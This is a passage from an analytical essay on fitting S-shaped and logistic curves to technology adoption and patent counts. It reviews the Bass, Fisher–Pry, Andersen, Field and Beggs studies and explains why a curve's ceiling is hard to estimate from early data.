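| 4 | 2.33 | 230 | 679 |
| 6 | 4.39 | 168 | 936 |
| 8 | 6.52 | 104 | 863 |
| 10 | 8.13 | 56 | 578 |
| 12 | 9.09 | 27 | 315 |

Purchases driven by imitation overtake independent purchases within two years of launch. Sales peak at t = ln(q/p)/(p + q), which is 6.2 years after launch, at about 1.1 million a year. By then 46% of the eventual buyers own the product, slightly less than the 50% at which growth peaks on a logistic curve.

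The accuracy of such a forecast depends on its estimates of p, q and the size of the market. If only 5 million households ever want the product, every sales figure in the table halves, but the peak comes at the same time. If p is 0.01 instead of 0.03, which is still within the usual range, the peak moves from 6.2 years to 9.3. Before launch there are no sales to base these estimates on, so forecasters take p and q from similar products and estimate the size of the market separately.

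Bass tested the model on historical data for 11 consumer durables, and it reproduced the size and date of their sales peaks well. He later found that it fitted almost every product launch he examined, even though companies had changed their prices and advertising over time. These results show that the model describes past sales well, which is easier than predicting future ones.

A good fit to the Bass curve is also poor evidence of imitation. In 1994 Albert Bemmaor derived the same equation for F for a population in which people don't influence each other. They differ in how inclined they are to buy, and if that inclination follows a particular distribution, total adoption matches the Bass curve exactly. A marketing manager who takes a high q as proof that word of mouth works could therefore spend money encouraging it when it has no effect on sales.

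### One technology replacing another

Adoption usually means giving something else up. John Fisher and Robert Pry, who worked at General Electric, built this into *A Simple Substitution Model of Technological Change* (1971). Let f be the new technology's share of a market that it divides with an old one. Their model is

f/(1 − f) = e^(b(t − t0))

where t0 is the date at which the new technology has half the market and b is the speed. This is a logistic curve with its ceiling fixed at 100%, since Fisher and Pry assumed that a substitution which has gained a few per cent of the market will go to completion. Only two constants remain to estimate.

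Fisher and Pry fitted their substitution model to 17 cases, including synthetic for natural rubber, margarine for butter and detergent for soap. Two of the cases were in steelmaking, where open-hearth furnaces replaced the Bessemer process and basic oxygen furnaces later replaced the open hearth. A technology that wins the whole market may therefore hold it only until the next one arrives. Cesare Marchetti later extended the method to several competitors at once in his forecasts of energy use. The model assumes that a substitution, once begun, will run to completion, which would have been wrong for hybrid corn in western Kansas.

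Metcalfe shows why a logistic curve appears in such cases, and his argument requires neither imitation nor thresholds. Suppose use of the new technology grows at a constant rate g1 and use of the old one at g2. The ratio between them then grows at g1 − g2. If s is the new technology's share, the ratio is s/(1 − s), and it follows that

ds/dt = s(1 − s)(g1 − g2)

A new technology's market share follows a logistic curve if its sales grow at a constant percentage rate while the old technology's sales shrink at a constant percentage rate. For example, if the new technology's sales grow by 40% a year and the old one's shrink by 4%, both compounded continuously, the new one takes ten years to go from 10% to 90% of the market. Growth in its share slows because there is less of the market left to take, so the share can level off near 100% while sales are still growing exponentially.

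With more than two technologies, each one's share still changes according to how its growth compares with that of its rivals. Metcalfe calls this the logistic law and distinguishes it from the logistic curve, which appears only when there are two rivals and both grow at constant rates. The law is nearly a matter of arithmetic, so no data could refute it. Data can test whether the difference in growth rates stays constant, and Metcalfe gives several reasons to doubt that it does. Factories may not be able to supply the new product fast enough, users and makers improve it as it spreads, and makers of the old technology respond by improving theirs, as builders of sailing ships did when steamships arrived.

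### Tests of other curves

If those rates change, the curve may be lopsided. Metcalfe cites evidence that many adoption curves have their inflection point below half the ceiling, as a Gompertz curve does. Hamblin and colleagues, who preferred the Gompertz to the logistic in all 17 of their data sets, also compared it with a model of successive exponentials. That model assumes that an invention spreads through several markets at different rates, and that overall growth drops to a lower constant rate each time a market fills up. For airline travel, this model needed six constants, compared with three for the Gompertz. They concluded that the separate periods of exponential growth were an artefact of using the wrong mathematics.

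They fitted accumulated use rather than the share of users, so their results are weaker evidence about adoption than they seem. They also describe Griliches's data as cumulative acreage, but he fitted the share of acreage planted with hybrids each year. Farmers keep planting hybrid corn after that share levels off, so cumulative acreage keeps rising. Accumulated use levels off only when people stop using the product. A Gompertz curve may therefore be right for the lifetime of a product that people eventually abandon but wrong for the spread of one they keep.

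### A ceiling known in advance

Adoption is the strongest case for the logistic curve because it is measured as a share, which cannot exceed 100%. If 40% of households own a product, that share can grow by at most a factor of 2.5, whatever curve a forecaster fits. The same limit applies to the share of firms that use AI.

The ceiling of an adoption curve also represents the share of people or firms for whom switching is worthwhile, which researchers can check without the curve. Griliches could check whether his low ceilings occurred where hybrids were less profitable, and in general they did. Someone studying a newer technology could ask people who haven't adopted it what would change their minds.

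Even with this bound, the ceiling can be hard to estimate. In his dissertation, Griliches put it at 53% for Louisiana and 60% for Mississippi and South Carolina. Three years later he thought the South as a whole would level off at about 70 to 80%, and he acknowledged that better hybrids or a better market for corn could raise a ceiling. But his possible error was limited, because hybrid corn's share could not exceed 100%, which is less than twice his estimate for Louisiana.

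## What later patent studies found

Unlike the share of adopters, the number of patents in a field has no obvious upper limit. Hornell Hart included patents among his S-curves in the 1940s, and the fullest test of whether patents follow such curves came half a century later. Birgitte Andersen, an economist at the University of Manchester, thought her colleagues had come to assume the S-curve without checking it. In *The hunt for S-shaped growth paths in technological innovation* (1999), she fitted logistic curves to American patents in 56 fields of technology.

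### Andersen's 106 curves

Andersen used all patents granted in the United States from 1890 to 1990. She counted each patent as 1 in the year it was granted, then reduced its weight by equal yearly amounts to zero after 30 years, because she assumed that the knowledge and equipment behind a patent last about 30 years. Unlike a running total, her patent stock therefore falls when new patents do not make up for the ageing of old ones.

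She then divided each field's record from 1920 to 1990 into periods of growth, each running from a low point in the stock to a high point. Two consecutive years of decline ended a period, while a single bad year did not. She left the declines out of the analysis. This gave her 172 growth periods, of which 140 had at least five yearly figures, the minimum she accepted for fitting a curve. In the notation used for the logistic curve earlier, her equation is

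S(t) = S0 + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

where S is the patent stock, S0 is the stock left over from earlier growth, and K is the ceiling on what the new period adds. The computer chose all four constants, S0, K, r and t0, separately for each period.

A curve had to pass three tests. Its R² had to be above .94. The last observation had to be at least 60% of the way to the ceiling, to rule out exponential growth. The first observation had to be no more than 10% of the way to the ceiling, or 25% if the period began in 1920, when her stocks start.

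| Type of technology | Growth periods of five years or more | Passed all three tests | Share passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 25 | 21 | 84% |
| Electrical and electronic | 32 | 23 | 72% |
| Mechanical | 56 | 45 | 80% |
| Transport | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Non-industrial | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| All | 140 | 106 | 76% |

Andersen took these 106 successes as confirmation that technologies tend to grow along S-curves. She was also impressed that 72 of the curves got more than 90% of the way to their ceilings, which suggested to her that outside shocks seldom cut a technology's growth short.

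Transport did worst, with half of its growth periods failing. Three of the 56 fields have no successful curve: pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, "other organic compounds" and "other transport equipment". Aircraft have one only for 1920–1933, and telecommunications only for 1920–1942. Andersen does not report which test each failed period missed. Some of the fields may still have been speeding up in 1990, in which case they could not have passed the 60% rule, whatever happened to them later.

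Of the successful curves, 34 took less than 10 years to rise from 5% to 95% of the ceiling, 52 took between 10 and 30, and 20 took 30 or more. The longest, for distillation processes, took 98 years. Andersen found no standard length and no tendency for cycles to get shorter over time.

### What accumulation does to yearly counts

If the number of patents granted each year rises and later falls, for whatever reason, the running total forms an S-shape, climbing slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The table shows a hypothetical field with two bursts of patenting and a lull between them. The logistic curve beside it has a ceiling of 440, a growth rate of 0.75 a year and its midpoint at the end of year 5.

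| Year | Patents granted | Running total | Logistic total | Patents per year on the logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 21 | 11 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 42 | 21 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 38 |
| 4 | 100 | 180 | 141 | 61 |
| 5 | 40 | 220 | 220 | 79 |
| 6 | 40 | 260 | 299 | 79 |
| 7 | 100 | 360 | 360 | 61 |
| 8 | 60 | 420 | 398 | 38 |
| 9 | 15 | 435 | 419 | 21 |
| 10 | 5 | 440 | 430 | 11 |

The yearly patent counts do not follow a logistic pattern. They drop in years 5 and 6, when the fitted logistic predicts a peak. Yet the R² for the running total is .98, well above Andersen's threshold, while the R² for the yearly counts is only .38.

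R² is high for the total because it compares the curve's errors with the whole climb from 5 to 440, and any curve that starts low and ends high will account for most of that climb. A straight line through the same ten totals has an R² of .97. The totals are also not independent, since each includes all the patents in the one before.

Andersen's ageing stock behaves differently from a plain total, though it isn't a stricter test. With her weights, the change in the stock from one year to the next is

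this year's grants − average yearly grants over the previous 30 years

The stock therefore grows whenever a field is patenting more than it used to, and levels off when patenting becomes steady. Suppose inventors in a new field work up to 100 patents a year and then keep obtaining 100 a year. A plain total would keep rising, but Andersen's stock would flatten at 1,550. Inventors would still be obtaining 100 patents a year at that ceiling, so it would not show that the field was exhausted.

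Her way of choosing growth periods also makes an S-shape more likely. Each period starts at a low point, when the stock has just stopped falling, and ends at a high point, when it is about to start falling again, so growth is likely to be slow near both ends and faster in between. This also helps to explain why so many curves finish close to their ceilings. When the data end where growth stops, the fitted ceiling will usually be near the last figure. The 72 curves that got past 90% of their ceilings are therefore weak evidence that shocks rarely interrupt growth.

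About a quarter of the 106 curves rest on seven yearly figures or fewer, and a dozen on only five, although each curve has four constants to estimate. One of those dozen looks like a mistake. For food, drink and tobacco equipment, Andersen reports a growth period from 1955 to 1959, with a starting level of 1,954.86 and a ceiling only 4.83 higher. On her other curves, the field's stock is about 3,070 in 1952 and 2,900 in 1964. The odd values match the calendar years, so she may have fitted the column of dates instead of the patents. Her published constants fit the sequence 1955, 1956, 1957, 1958, 1959 with an R² of .986, and she reports .9865. If she did fit the dates, five evenly spaced numbers passed all three tests for an S-curve.

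Her longer series are much harder to dismiss. In synthetic resins and fibres, one logistic curve fits 71 years of data with an R² of .995. The stock grew from a few hundred patents to tens of thousands over that period, and a straight line could not have followed that growth. But Andersen did not fit a Gompertz curve or any other alternative to her data. She chose the logistic partly because Kuznets had found that it described growing industries better than the Gompertz. Her results show that a logistic can describe most sustained rises in patenting, but not whether it does so better than another curve would.

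### Clusters of growth and the Second World War

Andersen defined a technology's take-off as the point where it reaches 25% of its ceiling. Take-offs fell into two periods, 1920 to 1934 and 1946 to about 1972, with none in between. She thought the pattern might fit Kondratiev waves, the roughly 50-year cycles that some economists see in economic activity, but considered her evidence too limited to tell whether they caused it.

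The edges of these bands partly reflect Andersen's rules for accepting curves. About a third of the successful curves begin in 1920 and had to be below 25% of their ceilings that year to be accepted, so they could only take off after 1920. Andersen pointed out a similar effect at the other end, where a curve that took off late would not have reached 60% of its ceiling by 1990.

Alexander Field, an economic historian at Santa Clara University, offers an explanation for the gap in the middle. *War Mobilization and its Impact on Patenting in the United States* (Field, 2019) examined patents granted between 1919 and 1960 in a range of manufacturing industries and found that the Depression did not reduce the number of grants. They averaged 41,224 a year from 1919 to 1929 and 44,077 from 1930 to 1941, but only 27,132 from 1942 to 1948.

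Because grants were so far below their earlier average, Andersen's stocks would have fallen in many fields. That would have ended one set of growth periods, and another would have started when patenting recovered. A technology that began to grow in the late 1930s might also have stopped growing before it reached 60% of its ceiling, and so failed her tests. The war could therefore have caused much of the clustering even if there was no long wave.

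Field argues that the wartime fall in patents mostly reflected a fall in invention. Motor-vehicle patents fell from an average of 2,411 a year in 1932–1940 to 1,393 in 1941–1948, and design work on new cars stopped for 30 months. Patents for fabricated metals fell by 40%, even though the war effort consumed enormous quantities of metal goods. Aircraft and ship patents hardly changed, which makes it unlikely that the general fall came from a shortage of patent lawyers or a breakdown at the Patent Office. Secrecy orders can't account for much of it either, because they were never placed on more than 200 applications a month, while monthly applications fell from over 4,000 in April 1940 to just over 2,000 in August 1943.

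Field thinks patenting fell because the war moved engineers from looking for new ideas to mass-producing goods based on old ones. Productivity figures support his explanation. But patenting soon recovered, so anyone who fitted a logistic curve in 1945 would have mistaken a temporary drop for a ceiling.

### When an industry does well

Patenting can also slow because business is good. In *Long-Run Trends in Patenting* (1984), the Australian statistician John Beggs compared patents with the growth of 20 American industries, including glass, soap, sewing machines and ice making, mostly between 1850 and 1939. He measured each industry against the national average to cancel out booms and slumps in the whole economy. When an industry's value added (its sales minus the cost of its materials) grew 10% more than national output, its patents grew about 1.1% less than patents in general.

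Beggs suggested that firms in a thriving industry have little reason to change products that already sell well, while firms losing business to another industry search harder for improvements. Many of the resulting patents may be for minor changes to old machines. If he is right, patents in a declining industry may increase as its sales flatten.

However, the relationship accounts for only 3.5% of the variation. It also appears to conflict with earlier work by the economist Jacob Schmookler, who found that patents rise with an industry's value added. Beggs replied that Schmookler had compared large industries with small ones, whereas he himself was studying what happens when an industry grows faster or slower than its neighbours. The economist Mark Schankerman was not persuaded, and argued in a comment printed with the chapter that the test needed to separate the industry that produces an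 invention from the industry that uses it.

Beggs also studied the yearly growth rate of all American patents from 1790 to 1980. He did not fit an S-curve, but looked for echoes, in which a burst of patents leads to others some years later. His model was

y(t) = e(t) + 0.264·e(t − 5) + 0.071·e(t − 8)

where y is the growth rate of patents granted and e is the unexpected part of it in a given year. About a quarter of any surprise returns after five years, and a further 7% after eight. Beggs took this to mean that inventors need about five years to absorb a new idea and patent something based on it, and another three for a second round. The second figure is close to the square of the first, as one would expect if each round sets off the next in the same proportion.

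The result disappeared when he divided the series into shorter periods or used patent applications instead of grants. Schankerman doubted that ideas in every field would take the same time to spread, and suspected that the business cycle had produced the result. Beggs warned that nearly every method he tried for removing the long-term trend left a slow wave in the data, and that such waves are easy to create by accident. His warning applies equally to Andersen's clusters.

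### Invention outside the patent system

Like Sanders, the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan doubted that patent totals measure invention. In *Invention and the Patent System* (1964), a report for the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress, he estimated that American inventive output grew 105-fold between 1880 and 1960, and the effort put into it 345-fold. Patents granted to Americans grew only 3.3-fold, about as fast as the population.

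He measured output by counting published summaries of physics, chemistry and engineering papers that appeared to be by Americans. He measured effort by combining the numbers of research staff, professional society members and technical students. His output index grew by about 6% a year and patents by 1.5%, so the ratio of patents to inventions must have fallen by more than 4% a year. If the ratio had fallen as fast as invention grew, the yearly number of patents would have levelled off while invention continued to grow exponentially.

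The 105-fold figure is much less certain than it looks. The count of papers dropped after 1940, which Gilfillan attributed to military secrecy, so he extended the earlier trend in a straight line to 1960. At his average rate, growth up to 1940 would be about 33-fold. He also admitted that the index measured the rise of both invention and organised science, which had barely existed in the United States in 1880. Henry Shreve, whose inventions largely created steamboat navigation in the Mississippi valley, apparently took out one patent and published nothing. An index based on papers misses people like him, so it understates early invention and overstates later growth.

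Gilfillan had also tried counting important inventions, which gave a completely different result. A published list of 1,012 major inventions and discoveries showed no increase in American output since 1880, and his own list of 500 important inventions from all countries showed a decline of a fifth between the periods around 1885 and 1914. He rejected these results because an invention takes about 40 years on average to be recognised as important. That is a good reason to distrust such lists for recent decades, but when estimates range from no growth to 105-fold growth, they establish little about the total number of inventions.

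His main conclusion, that the share of inventions patented fell, holds if inventive output grew more than 3.3-fold, far less than 105-fold, and it is hard to believe that it didn't. Patents per million Americans declined from 254 around 1880 to 219 in 1961, while the country changed from one in which half the workers farmed to one with large industrial laboratories. Gilfillan also had reasons to expect people to patent less. The federal government, which had little need of patents, was supporting 61% of invention and the research behind it. Federal appeal courts had also become harder on patents, upholding only 18% of those that came before them in 1948–1954, compared with 31% around 1930.

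### The surge since 1980

Legal changes in the 1980s began to push patenting back up. Congress created a single federal appeal court for patent cases in 1982, and patent owners' rights became stronger. Patenting has risen sharply since then. Field finds strong circumstantial evidence that the legal changes contributed to the rise, but little or no evidence that they produced more innovation. He cites a review by the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, who found no clear empirical link between patents and productivity.

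Andersen's data include the start of this surge. Eight of her successful curves begin between 1983 and 1986, each with at most eight yearly figures. In her curve for electrical devices and systems, the stock reaches 95% of its ceiling by 1991. She treats such curves as technological cycles, but a change in the courts could have started several at once by making more inventions worth patenting.

The field in her study closest to AI is office equipment and data processing. Its curve, fitted to the years 1948–1990, has its inflection point in 1985 and in 2013 reaches 95% of its ceiling of about 52,700 patents. By 1990 the field had reached slightly more than 60% of that ceiling, so it barely passed the test, and the upper part of the curve was a projection. The inflection point also came three years after the new court opened. An S-curve fitted to AI patents would have the same problem, because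 a court ruling or a decision by large companies to keep their methods secret could bend the curve without any change in how fast AI was improving.

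## How a logistic curve is fitted, and why its ceiling is hard to estimate

Fitting a logistic curve means choosing K, r and t0 so that the curve passes as close as possible to the data. Hybrid corn was a fairly easy case, because Griliches knew that no ceiling could exceed 100%. For a patent stock or a measure of technical performance, the analyst usually has to estimate K along with r and t0. Data from the early part of the curve contain very little information about K.

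### Three ways to fit the curve

If the analyst knows K, ordinary linear regression is enough, because the logits, ln[y/(K − y)], lie on a straight line with slope r that crosses zero at t0. Suppose K is 100 and y is 12 in year 6 and 27 in year 8. The logits are about −2 and −1, so r is 0.5 a year and the line reaches zero in year 10, the midpoint. With more than two readings, regression finds the line that fits them best.

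When K is unknown, computers can replace Griliches's search by eye with nonlinear least squares, which looks for all three constants at once by making the sum

S = Σ w·[y − K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))]²

as small as possible. Each reading contributes the square of its distance from the curve, multiplied by a weight w. No formula gives the answer directly. Kucharavy and De Guio, in *Logistic Substitution Model and Technological Forecasting*, describe the usual procedure, in which a program starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them step by step until S stops falling. They also mention a shortcut: an expert supplies K and the computer finds only r and t0. That makes the search easier, but the ceiling is then the expert's opinion, and a good fit to early data does little to confirm it.

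Another method needs neither K nor t0 in advance. The analyst plots percentage growth against size and extends the line to the size at which growth is zero, which is the ceiling. If growth is 45% a year at y = 10 and 40% at y = 20, the line reaches zero at y = 100. But each growth figure is calculated from the difference between two readings, so it contains the errors of both. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, note that errors of a fixed size are more likely to spoil the estimated growth rate than errors proportional to y. A fixed error distorts growth figures most when y is small, since an error of 1 is 50% of a reading of 2 but only 1.25% of a reading of 80.

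### Errors in units or in percentages

All these methods assume something about how large the errors are at different levels of y. Suppose one curve misses an early reading of 2 by 0.4, another misses a late reading of 50 by 2.5, and both fit every other reading perfectly. The squared errors are 0.16 and 6.25, so the first curve fits better in raw units. But the misses are 20% and 5% of the readings, so the second curve fits better if the analyst fits the logarithm of y.

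When least squares is applied to raw values, the highest readings dominate the fit, because a 10% miss is larger in absolute terms there. Least squares on logarithms gives a 10% miss the same weight anywhere on the curve. Raw values suit errors of constant size, such as those of a thermometer accurate to within one degree. Logarithms suit errors that grow with the quantity, as when a survey misses roughly a tenth of all sales. The choice affects the estimated ceiling, K, because late readings contain most of the information about it, while early readings mainly determine the growth rate, r. The choice matters most for quantities that have grown many times over, such as the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

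A regression on logits weights the readings differently again. A small error in y shifts the logit by the error times K/[y(K − y)]. With a ceiling of 100, an error of one unit shifts it by 0.04 at y = 50 but by 0.21 at y = 5 or y = 95. Least squares squares these shifts, so the same error counts about 28 times as much at y = 5 or y = 95 as at y = 50. Griliches avoided the largest distortions by leaving out the extreme years.

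Forecasters often weight readings according to their level. Franses, in *The Gompertz Curve*, points out that they have to estimate the weights from the same data, and that the weights can then influence the forecast. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, prefers to divide each miss by the uncertainty of that reading, then square the results and add them up to get a sum called chi-square. The forecaster can then attach confidence levels to the result, but only if the uncertainties are right, and Modis admits that people can usually estimate them only roughly. When he updated a curve for American AIDS cases after ten years, the old figures had changed by up to 80%.

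The problem remains even when the records are perfect. The number of Americans who win Nobel prizes each year is known exactly, but it fluctuates around any smooth trend. The chi-square calculation requires the typical size of those fluctuations, which the analyst can estimate only by assuming a trend.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

When y is far below K, the term e^(−r(t − t0)) in the logistic formula is much larger than 1. Dropping the 1 from the denominator leaves

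y ≈ K·e^(−r·t0)·e^(rt)

or, in logarithms,

ln y ≈ (ln K − r·t0) + r·t

This is a straight line in time. Its slope is r and its intercept is ln K − r·t0, so the data determine only two numbers, which is too few to find the three unknowns K, r and t0. Any ceiling K will fit if the midpoint t0 moves to compensate. If r is 0.5 a year, doubling K moves the midpoint later by (ln 2)/r, or 1.4 years, and multiplying K by ten moves it later by 4.6 years.

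In principle, early data do contain a trace of the ceiling, because the formula above is only an approximation. The exact relationship is

y = (1 − y/K)·K·e^(−r·t0)·e^(rt)

so the logistic lies below the exponential by the fraction y/K. At year 5 of the earlier example with K = 100, that gap is still only about 8%.

The slowdown in growth is just as hard to see. When y reaches 10% of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, from 50% to 45% a year. If each yearly reading is typically off by 10%, independently of the others, the growth measured between two readings is typically off by about 14 percentage points, nearly three times the 5-point drop that would reveal the ceiling. More readings would average out some of the error.

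The table shows three logistic curves with very different ceilings, built to agree exactly in years 0 and 5. Their growth rates are 0.516, 0.5 and 0.487 a year, and their midpoints are at years 8.3, 10 and 15.

| Year | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.93 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 4.82 | 4.74 | 4.68 |
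| 5 | 7.59 | 7.59 | 7.59 |
| 10 | 35 | 50 | 80 |
| 15 | 48 | 92 | 499 |
| 20 | 50 | 99 | 919 |

For the first five years, the other two curves stay within about 2% of the middle one. Few historical series are accurate enough to tell the three curves apart over that period, yet by year 20 the highest is more than 18 times the lowest.

Three exact readings determine a logistic curve, so the effect of a small error is easy to see. The readings for years 1, 3 and 5 on the middle curve give a ceiling of 100. Rounding them to two decimal places, as in the table, raises it to 109. If the readings are left unrounded but the one for year 5 is 2% too low, the ceiling drops to 60, and if it is 2% too high, the ceiling rises to 287. If it is more than about 3% too high, no logistic curve fits, because growth no longer appears to be slowing. The ceiling is much less sensitive to error when the readings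 come later. With readings from years 5, 10 and 15, an error of 5% in the last one leaves the ceiling between 94 and 107.

All of this assumes that the true curve is logistic, and Sandberg and colleagues show that the problem gets worse without that assumption. They replace the term (1 − y/K), which slows growth, with other terms that also fall to zero at the ceiling. One of them leaves growth purely exponential until y reaches half the ceiling, and only then slows it. Even an infinite number of perfect readings below that point would give no estimate of K. Another set of their curves is identical up to an inflection point at 0.5, but has ceilings ranging from 0.67 to 1. So correctly identifying the inflection point isn't enough to estimate the ceiling without knowing the shape of the rest of the curve.

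Such a curve can easily arise if early adopters differ from everyone else. Sandberg and colleagues simulated epidemics in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%, with different levels of immunity and different incubation periods. Two very different combinations of these values gave the same infection curve for 18 days, after which the curves diverged sharply. Similarly, the first buyers of a new machine may be enthusiasts, and we can't tell from their purchases whether ordinary households want it. A logistic fitted to those purchases would still have a ceiling, but the ceiling would come from assuming a logistic shape. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

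### How large the error is likely to be

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured the error by simulation. They added random noise to data from known logistic curves and fitted about 35,000 curves to the results, varying the amount of noise and the part of the curve that the data covered. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half the curve and each reading is accurate to better than 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. Modis later quoted the confidence level as 95%, but it is 90% in the original summary.

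The errors grow quickly when the data cover less of the curve. Debecker and Modis (2020), in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, reproduce a chart of fits to data covering only the first 20% of a logistic curve. Among these fits, one with a growth constant 10% lower (1.0 instead of 1.1) could have a ceiling twice as high. This is expected from the algebra, because a slightly slower curve with a much higher ceiling can pass through the same early points.

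Debecker and Modis also treat this correlation as support for a real trade-off, in which slowing an epidemic increases the number of people who eventually catch the disease. The simulation cannot support that claim, because it shows only how errors in one fitted constant accompany errors in another when random noise disturbs the data.

The rule of thumb is also difficult to apply while growth is under way, because a forecaster can't tell whether the data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling, which is what they are trying to estimate. If a fit puts the ceiling too low, the data seem to cover more of the curve than they do, and the forecast looks safer than it is. The 20% figure also leaves out the risk that the process isn't logistic, since all the simulated data were logistic.

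Modis warns that fitting programs tend to underestimate the ceiling, flattening the curve as early and as low as the settings allow. Sandberg and colleagues describe the same tendency. Before the inflection point, the estimated ceiling tends towards twice the current level, and the estimated inflection point tends towards the present. In one of their simulated epidemics, growth peaked at about day 20. Until then, the fitted peak moved later with each new forecast date, so an analyst who refitted the curve every few days would have concluded each time that growth was about to slow.

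The three-reading example has no such downward bias, because equal errors moved the ceiling much further up than down. Analysts may introduce part of the bias themselves if they discard fits with an enormous ceiling or no ceiling, or set an upper limit on K, since either choice leaves the low estimates.

To compensate, Modis fits the curve several times with different weights and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling, which he usually gets by weighting recent data heavily. His forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. He replied, fairly, that this was within the expected error, but such a wide margin also makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound.

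Outside knowledge can improve an estimate of the ceiling more than a better fitting program can. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy readings from before the midpoint of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated the exercise 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth constant, and 1.04 when they already knew it. Knowing the constant brought the average closer to the true ceiling, but the estimates were slightly more scattered, with a standard deviation of 0.19 instead of 0.14. Both results probably overstate how well the method would work on a real technology. Sandberg and colleagues assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, which centred their starting guess on the true value and kept every estimate below twice that value, and forecasters rarely know enough to choose such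 a helpful range.

### Choosing between the logistic and the Gompertz

Franses noticed that Gompertz and logistic curves differ clearly in how their growth rates decline. On a Gompertz curve, the logarithm of the percentage growth rate falls in a straight line. On a logistic curve, it is almost flat at first and then bends downwards. In the K = 100 example, the logarithm falls by only 0.07 over the first five years but by 2.4 between years 15 and 20.

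His test follows from this. The analyst calculates the growth of the series each year as a difference in logarithms, takes the logarithm of that growth, and fits the equation

ln(growth) = d − c·t + τ·t²

where t is time and d, c and τ are constants. If τ is close to zero, the line is straight and the Gompertz is adequate. If τ is clearly negative, the line bends downwards and the logistic is the better choice. The analyst judges this by the t-value, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. By convention, a t-value beyond about 2 in either direction is too large to put down to chance.

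Franses applied the test to two series. For tractors in Spain, the t-value was −3.740, which supports earlier researchers' preference for the logistic. For cars in the Netherlands, it was 0.633, so he kept the Gompertz.

The test is quick and needs no estimate of the ceiling, but it can mislead. A value near zero may only mean that the data are too few or too noisy to show a bend. On a logistic curve the bend comes around the midpoint, so a series that starts well after the midpoint will look almost straight and be mistaken for a Gompertz curve. The logarithm is also undefined for years in which the series falls. Franses treats those years as missing, which may make growth look stronger than it was.

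He also used the straight line to fit the Gompertz curve. For Dutch cars between 1965 and 1989, the slope was −0.0988 with a standard error of 0.0095. He then calculated the ceiling implied by each year's stock. The ceilings ranged from 6.03 million to 6.45 million cars and averaged about 6.2 million. He found this stability encouraging.

The narrow range understates the uncertainty, however, because all 25 ceilings use the same slope, estimated from the whole period. If the slope is two standard errors steeper or shallower and the line still passes through the middle of the data, the 1989 stock implies ceilings from about 5.9 million to 6.8 million cars. That range is modest for a forecast, but 5.4 million cars were already on the road, so the remaining growth could be anywhere from 0.5 million to 1.4 million.

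### When an S-curve is appropriate

Modis, who estimated in 2007 that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves, thinks a forecaster should have a reason to expect logistic growth before fitting a curve. The thing that grows, which he calls a "species", must be able to multiply and must compete for a limited resource. He calls the limit its niche. The species must also stay much the same while it grows. A company that changes its business completely has in effect become a different species, so its old curve no longer applies.

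Modis also allows a second justification, that the data already closely follow a large section of an S-curve. This is much weaker, because a good fit doesn't show which resource is limited or that the limit will last. Modis himself says that a forecaster gains confidence by identifying the species and what it competes for.

The forecaster must also decide whether to fit the yearly figures or the running total. Modis would use the running total for sales of a new product, because its market eventually fills up, and the yearly figures for the size of the internet, because he expects the internet to last. The choice is less obvious for a company. A logistic curve fitted to Microsoft's yearly revenue implies that revenue will level off, while one fitted to the running total implies that yearly revenue will peak and then fall towards zero. In 2007 Modis favoured the running total and thought Microsoft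 could well have filled half its niche, which would have put yearly revenue near its peak. That revenue has since grown more than fivefold, before adjusting for inflation. Both curves had fitted the same data, and the fitting procedure could not have shown him which to use.

His forecasts apply only under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of event that occurred during the period the data cover. If competitors often launched powerful new products in that period, another launch does not excuse a failed forecast, but a nuclear war would. This condition is stricter than the one Pearl, Reed and Kish attached to population curves, because it specifies in advance which surprises excuse a failure. People can still disagree about whether an event qualifies, since almost any event is unprecedented in some respect.

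Kucharavy and De Guio point out that before fitting a curve, a forecaster has to decide what belongs to the system, and that this boundary is always partly artificial. A forecaster of electric cars, for example, has to decide whether hybrids count. If the boundary is wrong, the data mix several processes and no single curve will describe them well. They add that emerging technologies, for which a forecast would be most useful, often lack reliable data. They also quote Modis as saying that two people who fit an S-curve independently will never get exactly the same answer.

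They still prefer the simple logistic to more flexible curves because its constants are easy to interpret. When one logistic isn't enough, they add several together. For example, two logistic curves describe the running total of American nuclear weapons tests much better than one. The first has its midpoint in 1963, just after the Cuban missile crisis, and the second in 1983. According to the original analysis, the second curve was at 90% of its ceiling in 1994. But the total had already stopped growing in 1992 because of a political decision, a moratorium on American testing.

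Such sums of curves also make it easier to find a pattern in hindsight. Kucharavy and De Guio report that experts may need several weeks to find a realistic interpretation of a fit. By then the experts may have considered several other explanations, so the plausibility of the one they choose is weak evidence that the curves correspond to anything real. In *Application of S-Shaped Curves* (2011), Kucharavy and De Guio acknowledge that the logistic has failed in long-term forecasting but remains popular.

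### What a fair test needs

A close fit is weak evidence for a logistic curve until the analyst has tried other curves on the same data. For a series that seems to be slowing, these should include at least an exponential and a Gompertz curve. Even then, the curve that fits best may be the wrong one. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 warning by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated data from known processes and found that measures of fit alone were not enough to tell which model had produced the data.

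Curves with more constants nearly always fit past data more closely, so the comparison needs a penalty for them. One widely used measure is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

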